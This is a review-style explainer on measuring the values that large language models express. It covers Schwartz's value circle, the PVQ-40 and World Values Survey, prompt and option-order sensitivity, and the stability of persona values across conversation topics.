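# Robustness and controllability of the values that large language models express across contexts

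## What it means for a model to express values

When people ask a large language model for answers or advice, or have it play a character, its responses often put some things above others, such as safety above adventure or a friend's welfare above a promotion. Value expression refers to the priorities a model shows in its answers, advice or choices, regardless of what, if anything, underlies them inside the model. Researchers measure it mostly with questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists wrote for people. They want to know whether the priorities stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and whether they change when an instruction calls for it.

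### Text from context

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's context is all the text it is given at that moment, including instructions, earlier conversation and the question. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and ordinary use does not change them. So if the same question gets two different answers, the difference comes from the context or from chance in picking tokens.

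Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, a base model, can plausibly continue any document. In instruction training, developers then train the model on examples of requests with good replies, and often also on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, until it behaves like an assistant. Many instruction-trained models accept a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation with instructions that apply throughout. A persona is a person or character that someone tells the model to be, often in the system prompt.

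In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) assigned each persona in a single line, such as "You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium." If a model accepted a system prompt, they put the line there. Otherwise, they sent it as a user message and wrote the model's acknowledgement themselves. They gave base models a heading that introduced a conversation with Gandalf, and the models continued the transcript. A second copy of the same model then played a human user and opened with a topic, in one case the chess move 1. e4. After a few exchanges, the researchers inserted a question about values.

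A model told to play Gandalf should express different values from the same model told to play Sauron, because the instruction is different. Having just discussed chess should not change the values the model expresses.

### Schwartz's ten values

Measuring whether Gandalf's values have changed requires a list of values and a way to score them. Most work on language models takes both from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance from person to person, and serves as a guiding principle in life. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) derives ten values from three needs that every human group must meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival of the group.

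| Value | What it puts first | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through visible competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
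| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint where an act would upset others or break a norm | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

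The rows follow the order of a circle, so the last value is next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can often serve both. Achievement sits beside Power, for example, because a person who seeks success usually strengthens their position over others as well. Values on opposite sides conflict. Stimulation is opposite Tradition because seeking novelty tends to wear down old customs, and Achievement is opposite Benevolence because pursuing personal success leaves less room for helping others.

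Two axes summarise these conflicts. One runs from openness to change (independence and new experience) to conservation (order, self-restraint and preserving the past). The other runs from self-enhancement (one's own interests) to self-transcendence (the interests of others). Schwartz found this structure in samples from 67 nations. People in those samples differed a good deal in which values they ranked high, but much less in which values went together. He treats the circle as a continuum, so dividing it into ten values is partly a convenience. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that people can reliably tell apart some 19 narrower values.

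The circle also predicts that if a behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the 2001 Italian election as an example. Among 2,849 adults from the Rome region, voting for the centre-right correlated at 0.20 with Security and 0.14 with Power, and at −0.28 with Universalism, on the opposite side of the circle. These correlations are modest, though larger than those for income, education or age. The same pattern can be used to check language models. An instruction that raises a model's Power score should lower its Universalism and Benevolence scores. If all three rise together, the model's answers lack the structure found in human answers.

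### From forty portraits to a profile

Kovač and colleagues gave Gandalf the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40). Each item is a short portrait of a person, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait, in paraphrase, describes a man who cares about being wealthy and wants plenty of money and expensive possessions. This item measures the value Power without naming it, and respondents need no abstract idea of their own values to answer. Three to six portraits measure each value.

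To adapt the procedure to a model, Kovač and colleagues labelled the six answers A to F in random order and took the letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. They presented each of the 40 items separately after the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

Scoring takes three steps. The researcher codes the answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), averages the items that belong to each value, and then subtracts the respondent's average over all the items:

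centred score for a value = average of that value's items − average of all 40 items

The subtraction is needed because people use rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as important, and others keep to the middle. Suppose a model playing Gandalf averages 5.5 on Benevolence, 2.5 on Power and 4.0 over the whole questionnaire. Its centred scores are +1.5 and −1.5. If every answer is one step lower after the chess game, the averages fall to 4.5, 1.5 and 3.0, but the centred scores and Gandalf's order of priorities stay the same. The social science institute GESIS, which documents a 21-item version of the questionnaire, recommends centring for comparisons between people on the grounds that the relative importance of opposing values underlies attitudes and behaviour. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues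 (2026) centre the scores of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that differences in how models use the scale are not mistaken for differences in values.

When someone tries to change one value and leave the rest alone, centring can cause small shifts in the other values' scores even if the answers to their items stay the same. Power has three of the 40 items. If an instruction raises the answers to those three by two steps each and changes nothing else, the overall average rises by 6/40, or 0.15. The centred score for Power then rises by 1.85, and every other value's centred score falls by 0.15.

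Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the average rating may be meaningful, because a person who rates many values as highly important may be more guided by values than other people are. In their five main samples, the average was almost identical to the first principal component, the single dimension that captures the most variation in the answers. That dimension held between 27 and 46 percent of the variance, which centring discards by subtracting each person's average. A model's high average might only reflect a tendency to agree with whatever it is shown. But centred scores would not reveal a context that raised or lowered all its ratings by the same amount, so it seems wise to look at the raw scores too.

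### The World Values Survey

Schwartz's questionnaire compares the priorities of individuals. To compare countries, researchers often use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and completed seven waves in almost 120 societies by 2020. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. Its interviewers ask representative national samples a standard set of questions on subjects including religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. Researchers can also use the survey to compare models with people, by telling a model to answer as a person from a certain country and comparing its answers with those that people there gave.

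Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey association, and the political scientist Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two axes. The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, concerns the place of religion and authority in a society. The second, from survival to self-expression values, runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual freedom, tolerance and quality of life. *Values Change the World*, a World Values Survey brochure on the waves up to 2007, reports that the two axes together explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on key variables. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept very stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, even as many of them moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

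The map is based on ten measures, five for each axis, listed in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*. The traditional axis uses the importance of God, whether abortion can be justified, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home. The survival axis uses happiness, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality can be justified, trust in other people, and a choice among four national goals: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech.

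### Values, opinions and traits

Several of those measures are opinions on particular matters, and Schwartz objects to inferring values from opinions. Unlike values, opinions have a specific object. Several values can also lie behind the same opinion: a person may rank free speech first among national goals out of tolerance, or because they belong to an intolerant fringe group and fear the government. Opinions also change with events. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in the list of goals and found that the number of people classed as materialist changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A shift in a model's answers to such questions may likewise reflect a changed opinion on one subject, with no change in its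 broader priorities.

A personality trait describes how a person tends to behave, whereas a value describes what the person considers worth pursuing. Someone can value creativity without being creative, or conform habitually without thinking conformity important. For example, Gandalf's short temper is a trait, his care for the hobbits is a value, and his belief that the Ring must be destroyed is an opinion. A model playing Gandalf could get his temper right and his values wrong, and a reader who enjoys the voice might not notice.

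### Expressing a value and holding one

Even humans can report values they don't act on. Schwartz argues that people's value scores correlate with their behavior. *Basic Human Values* describes a game in which students divided money between themselves and an unknown member of their group. Of the students who rated Benevolence high and Power low, 87 percent chose the cooperative split, compared with 35 to 43 percent in the three groups with other combinations of the two values. Such evidence entitles psychologists to treat a questionnaire score as a sign of a value that the respondent holds.

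Inferring from a questionnaire score that the respondent holds a value is much less secure for a model than for a person. Schwartz defines values as beliefs bound up with feeling, and a questionnaire cannot show that a model has such beliefs. When a model playing Sauron picks "very much like me" for the portrait of a man who wants riches, the answer is evidence of how well it plays Sauron. Zhang and colleagues try to separate simulating a value from endorsing it by scoring each response on how far it complies with the value (1 to 6) and on whether it defends or criticises the value (−2 to +2). This helps, but both scores come from the text, so the second measures expressed endorsement. Whether a model without a persona has values of its own is disputed, but researchers can study the values models express without settling that question.

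Kovač and colleagues point out that the questionnaire's designers could also assume that a chat about some random subject would not drastically change a person's answers, so one sitting was enough. People's values do vary somewhat. Schwartz notes that coming across value-related words in a puzzle can make a value more likely to influence what someone does next, and that priorities at work or at home may vary around a person's general ones. But these are variations around a stable centre, and researchers first have to show that a model has one.

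### Wanted and unwanted change

Expressed values are robust if they stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the context changes, and controllable if they change as intended when someone tries to change them. A model can have either property without the other. If it expressed the same mild, helpful values when playing Gandalf, Sauron and Gollum, a chess game in the context would not alter those values, but the model would be useless for playing any of the characters. If it responded to every cue in its context, it might express Gandalf's values well for one question and then lose them when the subject changed. Kovač and colleagues therefore look for values that change with the persona but not with the topic.

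Researchers have to judge which conversation topics are irrelevant, because the score doesn't measure relevance. Chess is an easy case. But if the conversation had been about Saruman's treachery, a model playing Gandalf might portray him more faithfully by giving more weight to Security afterward.

Whether a model should express the same values across personas also depends on its purpose. Kovač and colleagues observe that an assistant may be safer if its values stay the same even when a user tells it to be someone else, because users can exploit personas for misuse. For example, a user who asks an assistant to play Sauron and then asks for advice about his employees should not get advice based on Sauron's values. But a model used to simulate a population needs to express different values for different characters. The researchers' 60 Tolkien characters include Sauron, Morgoth and Gollum, and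 a model that makes them all as kind as an assistant fails to simulate their differences. The researchers suspect that training meant to prevent unwanted behaviour also makes models worse at playing villains. If so, improving a model as an assistant may make it worse at simulating populations.

A change in expressed values caused by a chess game is unwanted both when a model advises users and when it simulates a population. Two users with the same problem would get different advice because one of them had been playing chess. In the simulated population, the differences between characters would partly reflect the conversations they happened to have had. Psychologists have measures for both kinds of disturbance. Rank-order stability measures whether individuals keep their places relative to one another on a value, and ipsative stability measures whether one individual keeps its own order of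 values.

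## Stability when a question is reworded or repeated

A chess game adds a lot of text to a model's context, but researchers can also test much smaller changes, such as replacing "opinion" with "view" in a question, reversing the order of the answers, or asking the same question again. If these also change the model's value scores, a difference between Gandalf's scores before and after the chess game may not be caused by the game.

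### Why the same question gets different answers

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when a question's wording, format or order of options changes but its meaning does not. Three other things can be mistaken for it.

Some variation in a model's answers comes from the random selection of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. At temperature 1, a model that assigns "agree" a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent will probably produce both answers over ten runs of an identical prompt. Researchers who ask each wording only once could mistake this randomness for an effect of wording.

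Models can also favour an option for its position or label, whatever its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measure one form of this, which they call A-bias. They present the answers in every possible order, keep the labels A, B, C in place, and calculate:

A-bias = | average probability of label A − 1 ÷ number of options |

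If a question has two options and each is labeled A half the time, an unbiased model gives label A an average probability of 0.5. A model that gives A a probability of 0.8 regardless of content has an A-bias of 0.3. When asked about its sex, this model would seem to represent a mostly male population if "male" is listed first and a mostly female one if "female" is. Researchers can remove this bias by averaging over all the orders, but they cannot average over all wordings of a question because nobody can list them all.

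Two similar questions may differ in meaning, so researchers have to check that their paraphrases are equivalent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, point out that someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. A model whose answer changes between those two questions is not being inconsistent. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, had three undergraduates answer the PVQ-40 in its original and paraphrased forms. Their choices agreed 95 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the time on a sample of everyday dilemmas, so it would be unreasonable to expect higher agreement from a model.

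### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can argue that a value questionnaire given to a language model measures the questionnaire's format rather than the model's values. Models' answers often change when a question is altered in ways that preserve its meaning, and a score that changes in this way depends on something other than the value it is meant to measure.

Much of the early evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose among two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language models, 10 of which used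 prompts meant to force a choice.

When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction that forced a choice, all ten of their models often failed to choose. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to 76 percent of the propositions, and three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions gave none. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore often produces an answer that the model would not normally give.

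The researchers then tested paraphrases on two models that did pick an option under pressure, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Every prompt warned that the user would lose their job if the model did not pick an option, and only the opening question changed, across ten wordings. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the two axes, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14.

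In a last experiment, the models got no answer options and had to write a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions, and Mistral's did on 23. No majority answer changed from disagreement to agreement. Noise would have produced changes both ways, so the format probably matters. The models may tend to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece.

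Averaging over the order of the options does not always recover a meaningful answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. All the models substantially favored whichever option was labeled A. After averaging over orders, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the survey's results than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

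These questions ask about things like the respondent's sex, health insurance and recent childbirth. A model without a persona has no sex to report, so an even split is arguably its best answer. But the researchers found a related pattern with opinion polls and the World Values Survey, where models appeared most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This similarity may only show that the model's own answers are evenly spread, though earlier studies had interpreted it as a sign of whose opinions the model had absorbed in training.

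In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries. They gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the scale could therefore change whether a model looks more like Japan or more like Brazil.

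They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the models to act as a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Khan and colleagues count these as changes that should not matter, which is debatable. An applicant and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things in a letter, and people's judgements also shift when they have to justify them.

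Khan and colleagues also retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found unequal values too when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a "No preference" midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair among 11 countries. They conclude that the format largely created the preference. A forced choice might still reveal a slight preference that the midpoint hides, but a preference that disappears whenever the model can decline to choose is poor evidence of a deeply ingrained bias.

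These experiments establish the second premise, that answers often change when they should not. The conclusion also requires format effects to be large enough to hide any difference in values. In the paraphrase test, the models' exact coordinates were unreliable, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

### How large the effects are

When an answer changes, it may move only one step along the scale. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used 249 World Values Survey questions with eight prompts each. Answers differed between prompts on 56.3 percent of the questions, but on 95.5 percent of the questions, more than half the answers fell on a single option or the ones next to it. This test is lenient for short scales, since an option and its two neighbours cover three-quarters of a four-point scale.

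Moore and colleagues answer the sceptics more directly. Using GPT-4, they generated about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing answers across different wordings. They scored inconsistency with a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. They found the distribution closest on average to all the model's answers, then calculated the average distance from it. Identical answers score 0, and a model that switches from certain support to certain opposition scores about 0.46.

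By this measure, models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 people in the study. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29. Most of the smaller models showed an order bias. The large models' consistency varied by topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Models were generally less consistent on controversial topics, which are often the ones researchers who study values care about.

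The comparison with people is somewhat generous to the models. A person's answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1, so an undecided person who says yes once and no once gets the maximum inconsistency score. A model that moves from 55 to 45 percent support also changes its preferred answer, but it scores only about 0.035. A model that always gives both sides 50 percent counts as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than instruction-trained ones across related questions. Because base models spread their answers so evenly in the census experiment, some of that consistency may reflect a lack of preference.

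Newer models still vary a good deal in how sensitive they are to wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to infer how much they would pay for hotel features. Rewording the scenarios changed the estimates little for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates ranged widely enough to include negative amounts for some features.

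Two recent results on option order seem to conflict. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed its answer options and found an average change of only 0.03. Models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 with fixed answers and 0.73 with open ones. But *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts, found that reversing the options usually reversed the apparent direction in which training had changed a model's agreement. The number labels still ascended from 1 in the reversed version, and because numbers on an agreement scale already suggest a strength of agreement, they conflicted with the reversed text. Individual changes may also cancel out in an average over many items, so a small average effect in one benchmark does not show that order can be ignored in another.

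Question order can also matter. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used four models to simulate respondents to an affordable-housing experiment. Switching whether questions about near or far housing came first changed a main estimate for every model, but the change for human respondents was indistinguishable from zero. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, so it cannot establish that models are more sensitive to question order.

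### Portraits and dilemmas

Researchers can ask a model how much a portrait resembles it, or what someone should do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of question to ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the PVQ-40 for the first kind and 15,000 questions based on advice-seeking Reddit posts for the second. Each of the Reddit-based questions offered four actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value.

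Five language models each revised the instructions for the PVQ-40 and the scenario test. Huang and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the five versions. It was 9.3 percent for PVQ-40 scores and 2.5 percent for how often models chose each value in the scenarios. In two other tasks, the prompt named a value and the model had to select the matching action or act as someone who held that value would. The coefficients for these tasks were 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Because these two tasks have correct answers, they test whether a model reliably recognises a value, not whether its own priorities are stable.

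The gap between 9.3 and 2.5 percent probably overstates the advantage of scenarios. The revised PVQ-40 prompts differ in more than wording. One replaces "like me" with "aligned with my approach", and another tells the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, so some of the variation may be a proper response to a different question. A PVQ-40 score also averages only three to six items, while each value appears as an option in 6,000 scenario questions. Thousands of individual choices could change without moving the overall percentages much.

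Other checks in the study suggest that the PVQ-40 is somewhat reliable. Each model had nearly the same value profile on a Chinese translation as on the English version, with correlations of at least 0.95. Human participants who saw five scenarios a second time, with the options rearranged, made the same choice 69.4 percent of the time. A model's scenario choices and questionnaire answers could each be stable and still indicate different values.

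Du and colleagues tested repetition separately from rewording in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked every question ten times and counted a question as flipped if its answer ever changed. The questions came from the PVQ-40 and a set of 1,613 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether parents should talk with a son about his gaming or ban games until he has done his homework. They also asked the models for opinions of about five sentences, ten times per question, and used another model to classify the stance of each response.

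| Model | Flipped answers, PVQ-40 | Flipped actions, dilemmas | Same stance in all ten texts, PVQ-40 | Same stance in all ten texts, dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 41.8% |

Repeating a prompt measures random variation but cannot reveal sensitivity to wording. Mistral-7B gave the same PVQ-40 answers in all ten runs, but only about 21 percent of its answers matched the originals after minor changes to the prompts. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option. It kept only 44.6 percent of its action choices when the options in the dilemmas were shuffled, compared with about 87 percent when only their labels changed.

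Dilemmas with two actions also give a model fewer ways to change its answer than a six-point scale does. When the researchers expanded the choice to six options, GLM4-9B's flip rate for actions rose from 0 to 57.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 27 to 18.7 percent, so the number of options explains only part of the difference. The number of options could also explain some of the difference that Huang and colleagues found between their six-point questionnaire and four-option scenarios.

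In the free-text test, no model kept the same stance on more than 58 percent of the questions. Some texts repeated the prompt without taking a position, so the inconsistency includes evasion as well as contradiction. The majority stance in the texts matched the multiple-choice answer for only 10 to 30 percent of PVQ-40 items, compared with 57 to 69 percent of dilemmas. The models' reported confidence correlated only weakly with the consistency of their answers.

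In the interaction test, a second copy of the same model argued against the first copy's answer for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9 percent of the dilemmas after one round, while Mistral-7B was the most likely to keep its choice. On the PVQ-40, the three models other than Llama tended to change their answers immediately, but even a move from "like me" to "somewhat like me" counted as a change. Arguments add new content, so changing an answer in response to them is a different weakness from prompt sensitivity. Du and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models.

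### Whether the answers fit together

A model could give stable answers that don't fit together as one person's values. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether the correlations between models' values resemble those found in people. They gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 narrower Schwartz values. Each model completed it 300 times under each of five prompts, with all the items presented together so that later answers could depend on earlier ones.

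The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire. Three others added an instruction to answer as someone with a particular name, a set of demographic details, or a short biography that the model had written. The fifth, the Value Anchor, added an instruction to answer as a person who cared about something specific, such as "obeying all rules and laws". These phrases came from a different questionnaire, so the prompt did not repeat the items the model had to answer.

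For each model and prompt, the researchers correlated every pair of values across the 300 runs. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the 19 values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. They rotated and shifted this map to fit one made from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and summed the squared distances between corresponding points, so a perfect match would score 0. The basic prompt scored between 0.42 and 0.92, the Value Anchor between 0.10 and 0.23, and the other prompts between 0.12 and 0.75.

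The Value Anchor works because it also changes the scores of values it doesn't mention. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on the circle also score high, and values on the opposite side score lowest. If a prompt emphasises obeying rules, for example, the model should also rate Security higher and Stimulation lower. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores rise and fall around the circle roughly like a sine wave, which produces the human-like correlations.

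Rozen and colleagues conclude from the basic prompt that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent value priorities. That conclusion seems too strong if it rests on the correlations alone. The circular pattern of values in human data comes from differences between thousands of people, so even a person with perfectly coherent values would not reproduce it by retaking the test. Repeating one prompt 300 times also often produced almost no variation, which left nothing to correlate. Stronger evidence against coherence is that some models gave conflicting answers to items that measure the same value.

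The Value Anchor's success shows that models can apply the relations between values when an instruction gives them a starting point, but it provides little evidence of what they express without one. Just naming a value may not be enough. When Moore and colleagues added the name of a value to a 21-item version of the questionnaire, the relevant name affected the answers no more than unrelated ones did. With fuller value prompts, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found human-like correlations in every model tested, and larger or generally more capable models did not consistently match the human pattern better.

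### Choosing a measurement for a claim

One answer to one wording of a question is evidence about that prompt and little else. To claim that a model favours Universalism over Power, researchers should average over paraphrases, option orders and repeated runs, and show that the difference between the two values is larger than the variation between prompts. They should also offer a neutral answer where neutrality is possible. A questionnaire used this way can support broad rankings of a model's values. Researchers need stronger evidence to claim that a model's values resemble those of a particular country, because the differences between countries can be smaller than the effect of reversing the answer scale.

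Some format bias is acceptable when comparing models if it affects them all similarly. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, while limiting its conclusions to positions on that test. But format bias can differ between models, for example when one strongly favors the second option and another does not, so even relative comparisons need a check on option order.

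Realistic scenarios are better for testing claims about the advice models give. Researchers should report how many individual recommendations change as well as the overall percentages, because opposite errors can cancel out in the percentages but still affect the users who receive them. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend testing models in the setting that prompted the concern. For example, researchers concerned about political bias in a model's writing should examine that writing.

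For simulated populations, the correlations between values are a useful additional test, because stable answers are not enough. To test whether a conversation about chess changes the values a model expresses as Gandalf, researchers can use the same questionnaire wording before and after the conversation. This removes any effect of wording that is equal in both cases, but they still need to repeat the test with other wordings because the conversation's effect may depend on the wording.

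## Stability across conversations on unrelated topics

If a model playing Gandalf answers the same questionnaire after a chat about grammar and after a joke, its scores will usually differ a little. Whether the difference matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. Comparing characters requires Gandalf to keep scoring higher than Sauron on Benevolence, while studying Gandalf alone requires him to keep ranking Benevolence above Power. Psychologists measure these two kinds of stability separately, and a model can show one without the other.

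### Two kinds of stability

To calculate rank-order stability, a researcher orders the individuals by their scores on one value in two contexts and correlates the two orders. For ipsative stability, the researcher orders one individual's values in each context and correlates those orders. Kovač and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient for both. For n ranked items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

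where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Suppose a model plays four kind characters and gets these Benevolence scores:

| Character | After grammar | Rank | After a joke | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 5.1 | 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Frodo | 4.9 | 2 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gandalf | 4.8 | 3 | 4.7 | 4 | 1 |
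| Aragorn | 4.6 | 4 | 4.9 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0, and the characters have no rank-order stability on Benevolence. But if all four rank Benevolence above Security and Security above Power in both contexts, each character's order of values stays the same, and ipsative stability is 1. The scores reliably show that Sam cares more about other people than about power, but not whether he cares about them more than Frodo does.

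No score in the table moves by more than 0.3, but the order changes completely because the characters' scores started so close together. Rank-order stability therefore falls when conversations move the scores more or when the characters are more alike.

It also does not detect any shift that all the characters share. If the joke lowered every character's Benevolence score by two points, the order of the characters on Benevolence would stay the same, even if Benevolence fell from first to last place in every profile.

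### Twenty-one models and five topics

Kovač and colleagues applied both measures to 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. The models played the 60 Tolkien characters and, in a separate test, 50 famous real people, including Leonardo da Vinci, Rosa Parks and Joseph Stalin.

A second copy of the model played the user and had to keep every reply to one sentence. The researchers wrote its opening message to set one of five topics: correcting a sentence's grammar, telling a joke, writing a poem together, explaining the significance of the Battle of Hastings, or playing chess. The two copies then exchanged three messages before the copy being tested answered an item from the PVQ-40.

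For each of the ten possible pairs of the five topics, the researchers calculated the rank-order correlation for each of the ten values, then averaged over values and pairs. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, so testing one model on the Tolkien characters took 60,000 questionnaire answers.

The most stable model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, which scored 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the real people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. Neither version of GPT-3.5 scored above 0.20 with the Tolkien characters, and the Llama 2 and Phi models were generally less stable. Storing Mixtral's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory, lowered its score with the Tolkien characters from 0.43 to 0.30.

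The researchers suspected that the Llama 2 chat models did badly because they received the persona in a system prompt, but putting it in a user message instead did not help.

In the ipsative stability test, models without a persona answered the questionnaire with the answer options in 50 different orders. Mixtral scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B scored 0.73. The chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.47, and its base version scored 0.17. Every instruction-trained model had higher ipsative stability than its base version, but instruction training had no consistent effect on rank-order stability.

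These ipsative scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers calculated stability separately for each order of the answer options, so a tendency to pick a certain letter would affect the answers in the same way after every topic and could make a profile look more stable.

### How stable people are

Kovač and colleagues compared the models with people from two long-term studies. Rank-order stability was 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for young adults followed from age 20 to 28, and no model reached either figure.

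This comparison favours the models because the people had years of new experiences between questionnaires, while the models had only a change of topic. The people were also at an age when values are still developing, whereas Gandalf's character is well established. A model that falls short of these human figures is therefore quite unstable, but one that matches them is not necessarily as stable as a person. The same caution applies to ipsative stability, where Mixtral and Qwen-72B scored higher than the people in both studies (0.66 and 0.59).

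The human figures also vary between studies. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. Rank-order stability averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last. Ipsative stability over the 12 years averaged 0.61. By this standard, Mixtral's characters kept their order across a change of topic about as well as Dutch people did over 12 years.

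Stability between the first two Dutch surveys, taken about a year apart, was only 0.53. Another 11 years lowered it by less than 0.1, so much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 probably comes from imprecise answers rather than changes in values. A perfect correlation is therefore an unrealistic standard for models too. Comparing models with people who retake the questionnaire after a short conversation would be fairer, but none of these studies did that.

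### Characters become more alike in longer conversations

To limit computation, Kovač and colleagues tested rank-order stability in longer conversations only with Mixtral and the Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.17 after 35 and 0.16 after 43. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout.

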